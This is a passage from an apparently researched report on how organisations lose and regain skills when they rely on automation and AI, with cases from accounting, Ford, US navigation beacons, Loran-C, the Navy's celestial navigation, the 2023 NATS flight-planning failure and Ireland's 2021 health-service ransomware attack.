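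Many more clinicians have answered surveys about losing skills than have taken part in studies that measured skill loss. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% were at least "mildly" concerned about skill loss. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more worried. According to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*, 70% of the surveyed doctors worried about skill loss among medical students and doctors in training.

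Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a survey in which 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about "deskilling" due to over-reliance on AI. Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals, sponsored the survey. Patients have little chance to see what their doctors can do without AI, so their answers must come mostly from general worry or the news, and doctors' answers may partly come from the same sources. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the figures for doctors and nurses without naming the sponsor.

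These surveys are good evidence that clinicians would take the subject seriously, and perhaps that they would accept some practice without AI. They don't reliably show how much skill anyone has lost, because people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. The airline pilots, for example, thought they were still highly skilled but flew below the certificate standard.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues systematically reviewed the medical literature in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) and found little measurement of deskilling there either. Of the 22 articles they included, six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Natali and colleagues distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", which is close to never learning the skill at all.

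Hospital executives disagree about whether it would matter if clinicians lost skills to AI. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to keep, and says everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, remembers worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

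If Chehade is right, never learning the old skill was mostly harmless here because better technology removed much of the need for it. But this is one surgeon's recollection, without figures, and it covers "many" complications, not all. The conclusion also holds only if the newer equipment is working.

### Are fewer newcomers learning the work?

People can learn to do a job without automated help only if someone hires them, or at least trains them, to do it. Employers that use AI in place of junior staff may later have too few experienced people. Studies published in 2026 have conflicting findings on whether this has begun.

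Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused at least part of the decline.

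The findings may differ because they come from different countries, or because employment and new hires are different measures. Headcount is especially slow to reflect a change in hiring. Suppose an office has 100 staff, and each year five people retire and five beginners replace them. If it starts hiring four beginners a year instead, it will still have 95 staff after five years, but the number with less than five years' experience will have fallen from 25 to 20. So the supply of future experts in France could be shrinking even though headcount is stable.

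Even a proven fall in hiring would be only indirect evidence that people never learn to work without automation. A firm that hired fewer beginners could still have enough skilled staff if each beginner learned the work well, or if people joined later from other jobs. A firm could also hire as many beginners as ever without teaching any of them to work unaided. In the hypothetical claims office, six of the ten remaining staff could not process a claim by hand, but any labour-market study would count all six as employed. Hiring data are even weaker evidence in medicine, where a hospital may fill every training post while its junior doctors do most of their work with AI.

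Employers could get more direct evidence by giving newcomers a task without AI and comparing them with earlier newcomers at the same career stage. They would have to start soon, because every year there are fewer beginners who learned the work before AI to compare them with.

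## Organisations that returned to manual work

In 2015, the managers of a Finnish accounting firm permanently removed a program and learned only later that their accountants could no longer do the work it had done. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstruct how the firm lost this ability and began to regain it.

### A program that worked

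The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with complex accounts. Buildings, machines and other *fixed assets* lose value over time. Finnish accountants often write off this loss at one rate in a company's accounts and at another for tax, and someone has to record the difference every year.

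Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, the client writes off €10,000 a year. For tax, it deducts 25% of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. The differences are €15,000 and €8,750. If nobody records them, the books are wrong by €23,750 after two years, and a large client may own thousands of assets.

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. That year the firm bought a specialised program to run alongside its new accounting system. The accountants entered each asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the figures, recorded the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The program's maker updated it when the tax rules changed, and the reports included answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

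Errors became rare, and the accountants had much less correspondence with the tax office. They were legally responsible for the reports but gradually stopped checking them. One recalled pasting the program's answers straight into her replies. Another often stopped listening during training, assuming the program would handle any new rules. A third saw no danger in relying on it because "it worked".

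### What happened when managers removed it

The managers had no complaint about the program, but in 2015 they wanted to run all the firm's accounting on one system. The system they chose had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use Excel spreadsheets for these. The accountant the firm had appointed as the program's "key user", who kept up with the rules and taught the others, disliked the decision and soon left.

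Nobody recorded the differences after that. The program had always done it automatically, and the remaining accountants did not know it needed doing. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. AccComp hired consultants from the program's maker, who calculated the missing figures with a spreadsheet model. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

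An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), adds that the people planning the new system had left out what they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences. In this version, the entries were missing for two years.

The errors were therefore partly due to poor planning of the software change, since a careful list of what the old program did might have prevented them. But the loss of skill also made the planning worse. The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but could not ask for this one because they did not know the old program had it. A skilled accountant would probably also have noticed the gap when closing the first year's books.

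The accountants found returning to manual work exhausting, but that is weak evidence of lost skill, because the work was also slow and tedious before 2008. The missing entries are better evidence, because people who understood the work would have known to make them.

### How good the evidence is

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 were at AccComp, two at the program's maker and one at the national association of accounting firms. The interviews began in November 2016, so the interviewees described the years with the program from memory. Only four interviewees had experienced the loss of skill first-hand, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. However, outsiders noticed the effects of the loss, whereas no errors had occurred in Ehsan and colleagues' radiotherapy study.

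According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2018 account, at least one of the four had not done fixed-asset accounting before the program arrived, so she had little skill to lose. The firm used the program for seven years according to the 2023 article, but for more than ten according to the 2018 account, so the case gives only a rough idea of how quickly the skill disappeared.

### The causal loops

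Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal loop diagram, which shows how a change in one thing affects others and eventually feeds back on itself. They based it on a standard pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy for a problem weakens a slower, more lasting one. Their example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping better. At AccComp, the problem was a burdensome task.

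| Loop | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Practice | People do the task attentively, become skilled, and find it less of a burden |
| Reliance | People hand the task to the software, and the burden falls at once |
| Complacency in individuals | People who rely on the software stop paying attention and lose skill, so the task would be harder by hand, which makes the software more attractive |
| Complacency in management | The software saves time and results look good, so managers stop enforcing training, and staff pay less attention and lose skill |

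Software makes the work easier from the first day, while practice takes years to do the same. Once people rely on the software, the two kinds of complacency lead them to practise even less.

One step in the individual loop, the task becoming harder to do by hand, is difficult to notice while the software is running because nobody is doing the task manually. At AccComp it became apparent only after the old software was removed, when the accountants pleaded with managers to add its functions to the new system. The managers initially refused because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves.

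The management loop differs from Gan and Gan's model, in which managers foresee the loss of skill and decide how much to accept. AccComp's team leader said that while the program was in use, the firm had not recognised that skill could be lost. The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where some figures came from and was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report.

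Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built the diagram from these interviews, so its fit with the interviews does not confirm it. They showed it to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing and said colleagues had already been discussing the problem. Their response makes it more likely that the mechanism operates elsewhere, but the diagram has no numbers, so it cannot predict how long another firm would take to lose a skill.

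### Why explanations and an expert did not prevent the loss

The accountants could press F1 to see the steps behind an action in the program, or extract a spreadsheet showing how it had calculated a value. The program's maker also offered training. The program was always right, so the accountants had few questions and rarely used the explanations. The team leader later said they should have used them more.

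Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that explanations can even encourage reliance, because people feel safe not understanding something if they can look it up later.

The appointed expert learned the rules and tried to teach them. But training outside the firm was compulsory only for the expert, and nobody checked what the other accountants knew. The firm could therefore believe it had kept the skill when it was relying heavily on one person. When managers dropped the program, the firm needed that skill, but the expert left because of the decision. Other firms could easily have the same problem, since an expert in a particular program has good reason to look for another job when managers drop it.

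### How the firm recovered

The accountants could still open the files of long-standing clients in an offline version of the program. They copied its report forms into Excel and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated the figures. They also studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses. This time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals as they learned, and the firm paid the program's maker for help with the hardest cases.

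By mid-2017, about two years after the removal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. This gives only a rough idea of how long it takes to restore skills, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not report when the accountants could handle a given amount of work, or whether they regained their 2008 level. The recovery also took time from other work. One accountant who had mainly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

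Most of what AccComp's accountants needed was still available outside their team. The product's maker was still in business and willing to sell help to AccComp, even though AccComp had dropped the product. Other people still taught the subject, and some colleagues still knew it. AccComp also had time, because it could correct the books afterwards.

Recovery would have been much harder if the maker had closed or if AccComp had deleted the old files. If every accounting firm had used such programs for thirty years, there might have been nobody left to teach the course. Two years is also too long for work that nobody can put right afterwards, such as paying for people's medicines.

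The case supports the argument in *AI Debris* that abilities do not return by themselves. Removing the program only exposed the loss, and the firm had to do separate, expensive work to repair it. *AI Debris* also warns that staff may keep using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal best practice. AccComp's accountants deliberately did something similar when they worked out their manual method from the program's forms. That was sensible because the program had been reliable. If managers had removed it for making mistakes, the accountants might have repeated those mistakes by hand.

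After AccComp returned to manual work, its managers later tried to automate the repetitive parts in the new system, but this time they wanted the whole team to understand it. The team leader thought thin profit margins made more automation inevitable. It is hard to say how much manual skill would be worth keeping if the firm never had to change systems again.

### Klarna and Ford

Some larger companies have since reversed part of their automation. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026), the Swedish payments company Klarna has gone back to hiring people for customer service. Klarna still uses AI, and its November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), announces an AI assistant that finds and buys products for customers.

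Klarna probably had little difficulty finding staff, because many companies still employ people to answer customers. New recruits would have to learn Klarna's products and rules, but experienced colleagues could teach them if any had stayed.

Ford needed people with much rarer skills. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the carmaker had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. They trained junior staff and reprogrammed AI tools that were working poorly. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had mistakenly expected to get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in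 its automated systems.

Ford kept using AI after calling back experienced engineers. The engineers rebuilt the tools to catch defects earlier, and Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that they now lead mandatory quality reviews. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a company can regain expertise by hiring than about whether it could operate if the tools stopped working.

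Ford could still find the expertise, but it took three years to assemble the 350 people. GoAuto describes them as "brought back, hired or promoted", so some had apparently never left. Others came from suppliers, which lost those engineers to Ford. If Ford had waited another ten years, many of these veterans would probably have retired.

Hiring the engineers probably cost Ford much less than the faults did. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, all 350 would cost $70 million a year. CarExpert, citing Bloomberg, reports that long-running quality problems had cost the company billions in warranty claims and recalls. *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026) reports that chief executive Jim Farley put the savings from lower warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars".

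Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality within a year, but it had been hiring engineers for three years. The AI tools also improved in that time, so it is unclear how much the engineers contributed. The quality problems were long-running, and over-reliance on AI may have caused only some of them.

### How such cases come to light

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by accident while studying how automation affected accountants' work and professional identity at AccComp. Three accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. The researchers point out that firms are often reluctant to disclose such a loss because it could damage their reputation. Ford described its mistake to reporters the same week it came first in the quality survey, when it could present the story as a success.

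News reports can also make such cases sound simpler than they were. Bradley (2026) writes in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI, but according to the executives, experienced engineers left before the company had used their knowledge. They may have retired or moved to other jobs, in which case Ford's mistake was failing to replace them or pass on what they knew.

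In other cases, the public learns why an organisation dropped a system but not how its staff managed afterwards. *AI Debris* gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned an experimental tool for scoring job applicants because it was biased against women. There is no independent account of whether the tool had changed how recruiters judged applicants. The Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits is much better documented, because parliament investigated after the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. *AI Debris* uses that record to describe harm to families, lost trust and unresolved responsibility, but does not cover whether officials could still assess applications unaided.

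The small number of cases can also look larger than it is, because several publications cover the same firm. AccComp is the subject of both the 2018 and 2023 accounts and provides the evidence for the argument in *AI Debris*. It is probably also the firm in *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a teaching case by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues.

These cases can show how an organisation loses a skill and roughly how long it takes to recover it, but not how common loss or recovery is. One published case could come from a group of ten firms that lost the skill or a group of 500. Firms whose staff can still do the work may change systems without anyone writing about it, and firms that cannot go back may keep a system they dislike. The known cases therefore come mostly from firms that lost a skill but could still recover it, and these firms probably recovered faster than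 firms that never tried would have.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested in 2018 that researchers compare firms that had kept a piece of software with similar firms that had dropped it. A software maker's list of former customers would be a good place to start, because it would also include firms that had no trouble after dropping the software.

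## How older equipment, staffed services and rules are withdrawn

AccComp's accountants relearned their work with outside help that the firm did not control. A fallback often relies on equipment and services that belong to others, who may have good reasons to withdraw them and may not know that anyone depends on them.

### Why a service gets dearer as people leave

Many services cost about the same to run however many people use them. If a service has fixed costs of £10 million a year, each user's share is £10 with a million users and £100 with 100,000. When people leave, each remaining user's share rises, which may persuade some of the remaining users to leave too.

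A fairly small difference in how many people leave at the start can determine whether the service closes. Suppose a telephone service charges its million users £10 a year, and 20,000 people give it up for every £1 added to the price. Then a website opens that does the same job. If 300,000 people switch permanently, the telephone service must raise its price, which settles at £20 with 500,000 users. If 400,000 people switch, no price will cover the service's costs. The table shows this second case, assuming the operator sets each year's price by dividing the annual cost of £10 million by the previous year's number of users.

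| Year | Price | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the website | £10.00 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | £10.00 | 600,000 |
| 2 | £16.67 | 467,000 |
| 3 | £21.43 | 371,000 |
| 4 | £26.92 | 262,000 |
| 5 | £38.24 | 35,000 |
| 6 | £283.33 | 0 |

The decline looks manageable for four years, but the service closes within the next two. Nobody in this example wanted that. The extra 100,000 people whose leaving led to the closure preferred a website. The people who stay longest are not necessarily those who need the service most, because someone with no internet connection and little money may have to stop using it in year 2.

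Unlike the losing method in Arthur's model, a service with fixed costs can disappear altogether.

Many public services are free to use, so a budget office calculates the cost per user and may decide it is too high long before the last users would have left. The operator can also cut its fixed costs by closing some branches, though this makes the service less useful to people who live near them.

### A radio service for pilots

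Flight service stations give American pilots weather reports and other information by radio, through hundreds of remote outlets. The stations received more than 22,000 radio requests a day in 1980 and now receive about 300, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *FAA to reduce RCO network*. Most pilots now get the information from mobile apps and data sent directly to the aircraft.

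The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the service, has withdrawn the outlets in stages. *Reduction of Remote Communications Outlets Used by Flight Service Stations* describes an earlier round, in which the FAA planned to close 666 outlets and reduced the number to 641 after public comments. In March 2025 the FAA proposed closing all the remaining outlets outside Alaska. It received 337 responses, many about safety, and decided in 2026 to close 674 outlets from 3 September and keep 262.

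AVweb's *FAA To Decommission 674 Flight Service RCOs* reports that the FAA expects to save $4.8 million a year, or about $7,100 for each radio outlet it closes. If all 936 outlets cost that much, the full network would cost about $61 per request at 300 requests a day, compared with 83 cents at 22,000 requests a day. With only the 262 outlets that would remain, 300 requests a day would cost about $17 each. These estimates leave out the staff who answer, and the 1980 network was different. Shrinking a network can therefore keep a service affordable for a small number of users, as long as they can still reach it.

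Some people who responded to the proposal worried about pilots in remote areas and about emergencies. The FAA replied that air traffic controllers would handle emergencies. For pilots who don't use the digital tools, AOPA passes on only the general advice to learn about other ways of getting information in flight. According to the FAA's *Flight Service Radio Frequency Reductions* (2026), a safety panel concluded in February 2026 that all the hazards could be safely mitigated. The panel met before the closures, so its conclusion is a forecast of how those pilots would fare.

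The figure of 300 requests a day also reflects how often pilots choose to use the stations while their apps are working. If the apps failed and only 5% of the 1980 demand returned, the stations would get 1,100 requests a day, nearly four times as many as now.

### Cash needs both shops and cash machines

Cash is harder to keep going than a telephone line because it needs both customers who carry it and shops that accept it. To illustrate with invented figures, a cash machine that costs £12,000 a year to fill, repair and insure costs 50p per withdrawal if people make 24,000 withdrawals a year, but £3 if they make 4,000. A shop that pays £1,500 a year to have its cash counted and banked spends 1% of its cash takings if they are £150,000, but 5% if they are £30,000. When one shop stops taking cash, its customers have less reason to use the machine, and if the machine is removed, the remaining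 shops take in less cash.

A country where people pay for nearly everything electronically, such as Sweden or Norway, might still want cash in case the payment system fails. But shops and banks equipped to handle an ordinary day's cash would have far too little capacity for that. If people normally make 5% of their purchases in cash, shops and banks would have to handle 20 times as much to cover all purchases. If they could handle double the usual amount at short notice, cash would cover 10%. Households could help by keeping notes at home, but only if shops still had a till, change and staff who knew how to take cash payments.

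No single shop or bank has much reason to pay to keep cash usable in emergencies. A shop that keeps accepting cash for this reason bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit would go to other people, and only if an emergency happens. Some countries have therefore considered making cash acceptance a legal duty.

### The closure of Loran-C

Loran was a radio navigation system developed during the Second World War. Ground stations sent low-frequency signals, and a receiver calculated its position from differences in their arrival times. The last American version, Loran-C, had 24 transmitting stations, six of them in Alaska. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is more accurate, but its satellite signals are weak, so an attacker can jam or imitate them fairly easily.

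In February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security said it would upgrade Loran-C to eLoran as a national backup for GPS, according to MarineLink's *DHS Adopts National Backup System to GPS* (2008). A year later the department requested no money for Loran. Its spokesman called Loran-C "antiquated" and said only a small part of the population used it, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009).

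The Office of Management and Budget's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2009) gives the official reasons for closing Loran-C. The closure would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. GPS had replaced Loran-C for nearly everyone, and several departments already had backups for their own critical uses. The budget office also said that Loran-C in its current state could not back up GPS, and that closing it "does not foreclose future development of a national back-up system".

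Much of this was reasonable. Ships and aircraft without a Loran receiver could not have used the signal. But the department had planned the year before to improve Loran-C, and the budget office judged the system mainly in its existing form. Closing the stations also removed the system that engineers would have improved.

Before closing the Loran-C stations, the U.S. Coast Guard (2010), which ran them, compared five options, including automating the stations and transferring them to another agency to build eLoran. According to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, an official US legislative history, Congress allowed the closure only after the head of the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm safety at sea and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the government did not need the stations as a backup to GPS. The Coast Guard began switching off the signal in February 2010 and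 expected every station to be silent by 1 October. On 15 October, a new law required the Secretary to finish a study of whether the country needed a single national backup for GPS.

### The backup that has not arrived

American officials have returned to the idea several times. A December 2014 law temporarily stopped the government from dismantling what was left of the Loran stations. A year later, two deputy secretaries told members of Congress that they were working on an eLoran system to provide accurate time and, later, navigation, according to RNTF's *US to Build eLoran Timing, then Navigation Network to Complement GPS Timing* (2015). RNTF, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, campaigns for such a system. In December 2018, Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS time signals, "subject to the availability of appropriations", so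 the order has no force in any year when Congress does not fund it.

In March 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio frequencies, opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS and described the country's reliance on it as "a single point of failure". Jacobson (2026), in *Wireless Infrastructure Association Signals Support of GPS Alternatives*, reports that the inquiry was still open in September 2026, when a wireless industry association asked the commission to propose a rule quickly.

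NextNav has offered to build a ground-based network if the FCC reorganises the 902–928 megahertz band, where the company would also run a 5G broadband business. The FCC has not yet decided on its application. In November 2026 the International Association of Fire Chiefs dropped its opposition and urged more testing (Keith, 2026, *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review*).

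Other users now depend on those frequencies. *NARUC Telecom Committee Opposes NextNav's 900 MHz Plan, FCC Pole Preemption Authority* (Athey, 2026) reports that a committee of state utility regulators wants the FCC to block the plan. The committee says that utilities' suppliers would have to change more than 160 million electricity, gas and water meters, which could cost $100 billion, or about $625 a meter. The estimate comes from opponents of the plan and assumes that every meter has to change, so the true cost may well be much lower. The meters also wouldn't obstruct a revived Loran, which used far lower frequencies. Still, they have made this GPS backup much harder to approve, although no utility installed them for that purpose.

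In December 2026, RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) was still calling for a national backup system. The latest encouraging sign it reported was an October remark by a Pentagon official, who mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases but gave no details. Britain may be moving faster. *UK MOD moving on eLoran* (2026) says RNTF understands that the Ministry of Defence has ordered a portable eLoran-based system for delivery within two years.

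The budget office said that closing Loran-C would not rule out a later backup, and legally it was right. A national backup has been a formal alternative for almost 17 years. The savings of $190 million over five years were real, but the people who approved them apparently had no estimate of restoration time to weigh against them, since none appears in the published reasons.

### Radio beacons that the FAA decided to keep

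The FAA was more cautious with its older navigation beacons. A VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) is a ground station whose signal pilots use to find their direction from it. According to Flying, the FAA reported that more than 95% of its VORs were past their economic service life and that replacing them would cost $1 billion. The agency decided to keep a smaller network for aircraft that lose GPS.

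FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen)* (2016) sets out the requirements for this network of VOR radio beacons in the 48 contiguous states. Pilots should be able to receive a VOR signal at 5,000 feet or more above the ground and always be within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of an airport where they can land without GPS. The FAA adopted these requirements after publishing a proposal in 2011, considering 330 comments and consulting airlines and the armed forces. It planned to reduce the number of beacons from 896 to 590 by 2030 (FAA, 2021).

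Few organisations describe a fallback this precisely, and the FAA has still had trouble providing it. By April 2026 it had closed 215 of the 303 beacons it intended to close. The programme then ended early for lack of money, according to *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026). The FAA stopped funding closures through the programme in July and is keeping more beacons than planned.

Most of the beacon equipment is more than 30 years old and, in Lawrence's words, "becoming unsustainable", so keeping extra beacons may not make the fallback stronger. The FAA has no contract for buying replacements and says it cannot afford to develop a new model. A 2025 survey found two suppliers with usable products. Other options include extending the life of some parts and stripping some beacons to repair others.

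The network also has gaps in its low-altitude coverage. FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to the agency's charting group, explains that in test flights some signals did not reach as far as expected, and that the programme ended before anyone had filled the gaps. Many beacons are also out of service. Because coverage has become "too complex to expect every pilot to determine", the paper proposes shading the gaps on pilots' charts.

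The FAA chose which beacons to close and gave its reasons and a list. Airlines and pilots sent in 330 comments about the planned reduction. The remaining network also has gaps and very old equipment, though nobody chose either. Losses of this kind are harder to oppose because there is no proposal to comment on, and airlines and pilots were never asked whether a beacon should be out of service for lack of a part.

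The gaps will probably matter most to smaller aircraft. The FAA is adding about 123 stations of another type, which measure how far away an aircraft is. Airliners with the right equipment can use these to keep flying their usual kind of route without GPS, but aircraft without it depend on the VORs. Some VORs also transmit voice from flight service stations. The FAA is closing 674 radio outlets, and 170 of them are these VOR voice channels, which removes one reason to maintain those VORs.

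### The US Navy and the stars

Celestial navigation lets a ship find its position without a network. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, notes the exact time, and calculates the ship's position from printed tables. The method is much less accurate than GPS and needs a clear sky. But no outside supplier can withdraw it, so a navy loses it mainly by no longer teaching it.

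The U.S. Navy says that its university training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and that the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Academy dropped it in the late 1990s and that training in the fleet ended in 2006. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped to run the Academy's navigation department, told the newspaper that the Navy had moved away from celestial navigation "because computers are great", and that the problem was the lack of a backup.

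The Naval Academy started teaching celestial navigation again in the summer of 2015. The Navy also added it to the manual of skills that every new officer must have, so that a later change of staff or timetable would not quietly remove it. The Los Angeles Times attributes the return to the threat of cyberattacks. In HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, a Navy spokeswoman says fear of cyberattacks played no part in the decision, but one of the instructors gives it as a reason for the course.

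The written requirement returned well before the ability to navigate by the stars. Ocean Navigator reports that the new teaching was a three-hour part of a longer navigation course and left out the core work of a celestial navigator. Three hours may be enough to show students that the method exists and roughly how it works, but they would need much more practice before they could bring a ship across an ocean with it. If Bainbridge is right about unused skills, they would also need to keep practising afterwards.

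Even so, the Navy was in a much better position than the officials who wanted a new Loran. It could find people to teach celestial navigation, and any ship with a sextant, a clock and the tables could practise on its own. It did not need new frequencies, money from Congress or other users who had kept their receivers.

### Rules that assume the system

Once most people use a system, officials start writing rules that assume its use. The FAA used to define air routes by the radio beacons (VORs) along them, and is now defining them by coordinates that an aircraft finds with GPS. When it closes a VOR, it also has to amend the routes and landing procedures that relied on it. According to Lawrence, the FAA had published 4,985 landing procedures that use satellite guidance by March 2026, and 1,290 standard ones that use a ground-based landing system. Switching a closed beacon back on would not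 restore its old routes, because somebody would have to design, check and publish them again.

Rules can also protect an older method. Some commercial operators must be able to get a reliable position fix every hour, and they normally use VORs to do it. This gives them a reason to keep the equipment and to complain about gaps. If the FAA changed the rule to suit GPS, these operators would lose that reason.

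Rules alone could remove the rest of the hypothetical claims office's fallback. If a new regulation required people to file claims electronically, the four remaining clerks could not lawfully accept paper claims until the government changed or suspended it. An exemption for outages, written in advance, would avoid this with almost no effort or expense. Without one, restoration time would include the time the government took to act.

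Staffing rules have a slower effect. With the software, ten people handle 1,000 claims a day, and a finance department might well make 100 claims per person the standard for deciding how many posts to fund. Suppose the manager then wants each person to work by hand one day a month. Even at the old rate of 20 claims a day, each would fall 80 short of the standard on that day. Over a month of 21 working days, the office would process 800 fewer claims than the standard of 21,000, a shortfall of about 4%. The manager would have to explain this every month, and could avoid doing so by cancelling the practice days.

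If software catches errors that people miss, a profession could reasonably decide that working without it is negligent. Patients and clients would usually be safer. But professionals would then have a reason to avoid working unaided, since they could be blamed for any mistake the software might have caught but not for gradually losing the skill. A standard could preserve some practice by permitting unaided work under supervision, or by having the software check the result afterwards.

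Such a standard would also make the loss harder to measure. Budzyń and colleagues needed clinics that still did some colonoscopies without AI, and no such clinics would remain if a medical body required AI in every examination.

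## Outages and cyberattacks as tests of the fallback

Even if every clinic had to use the software, it would still sometimes fail, and doctors would have to work without it. An outage is a tougher test than an exercise because nobody chooses the date, whereas AccComp's managers decided when to remove their program. Managers also can't pick their best people for an outage, and staff have good reason to try hard because real patients or passengers are waiting.

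An outage can also directly measure fallback capacity, if somebody records how much of the normal work people managed without the system. Even long official reviews can leave this out, though a British review of an air traffic failure included it.

### Typing in flight plans by hand

Airlines file a plan for each flight, and a computer system at NATS, the company that controls most British airspace, works out which part of the route crosses that airspace and sends the details to controllers. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what went wrong. The code DVL can mean either Devil's Lake in North Dakota or Deauville in France. The software confused the two, so the flight seemed to leave British airspace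 before entering it, and the system shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

Staff could still type plans in by hand, at about 60 an hour. The automated system handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, so manual entry provided about 8% of that capacity. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. At about seven minutes per plan on each terminal, NATS would have needed about 93 terminals to keep up with 800 plans an hour.

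The fallback also got weaker as the day went on. When the system failed, controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff had to spend most of their time updating flights already in the air, which left little time to add new ones. NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited flights in British airspace to 360 an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. Long-haul flights from outside the region were exempt, so actual traffic was higher. They began to relax the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last of them at 18:03.

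The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. The manual method therefore worked well for safety but badly for keeping flights moving. According to The Independent, airlines cancelled 1,600 flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, often for several days, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

NATS told the panel that about 200 more staff could provide 80% of the automated system's capacity by hand during the seven busiest months, for £10.75 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented all the harm from failures like this one and such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. But NATS, which would have had to employ them, said that so much manual typing would cause an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that the expense and the risk ruled out a fallback of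 that size, though it asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

A faster repair would have reduced the harm without any extra typists. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The manufacturer might have needed longer if NATS's engineers had not already ruled out several causes, but an earlier call would probably still have saved hours.

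### Four months without some systems in Ireland

Criminals attacked Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), with ransomware on 14 May 2021. Ransomware scrambles files so that attackers can demand money to unscramble them. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack, and staff across 54 acute hospitals and thousands of other sites lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones. They used pen and paper, mobile phones and fax machines instead.

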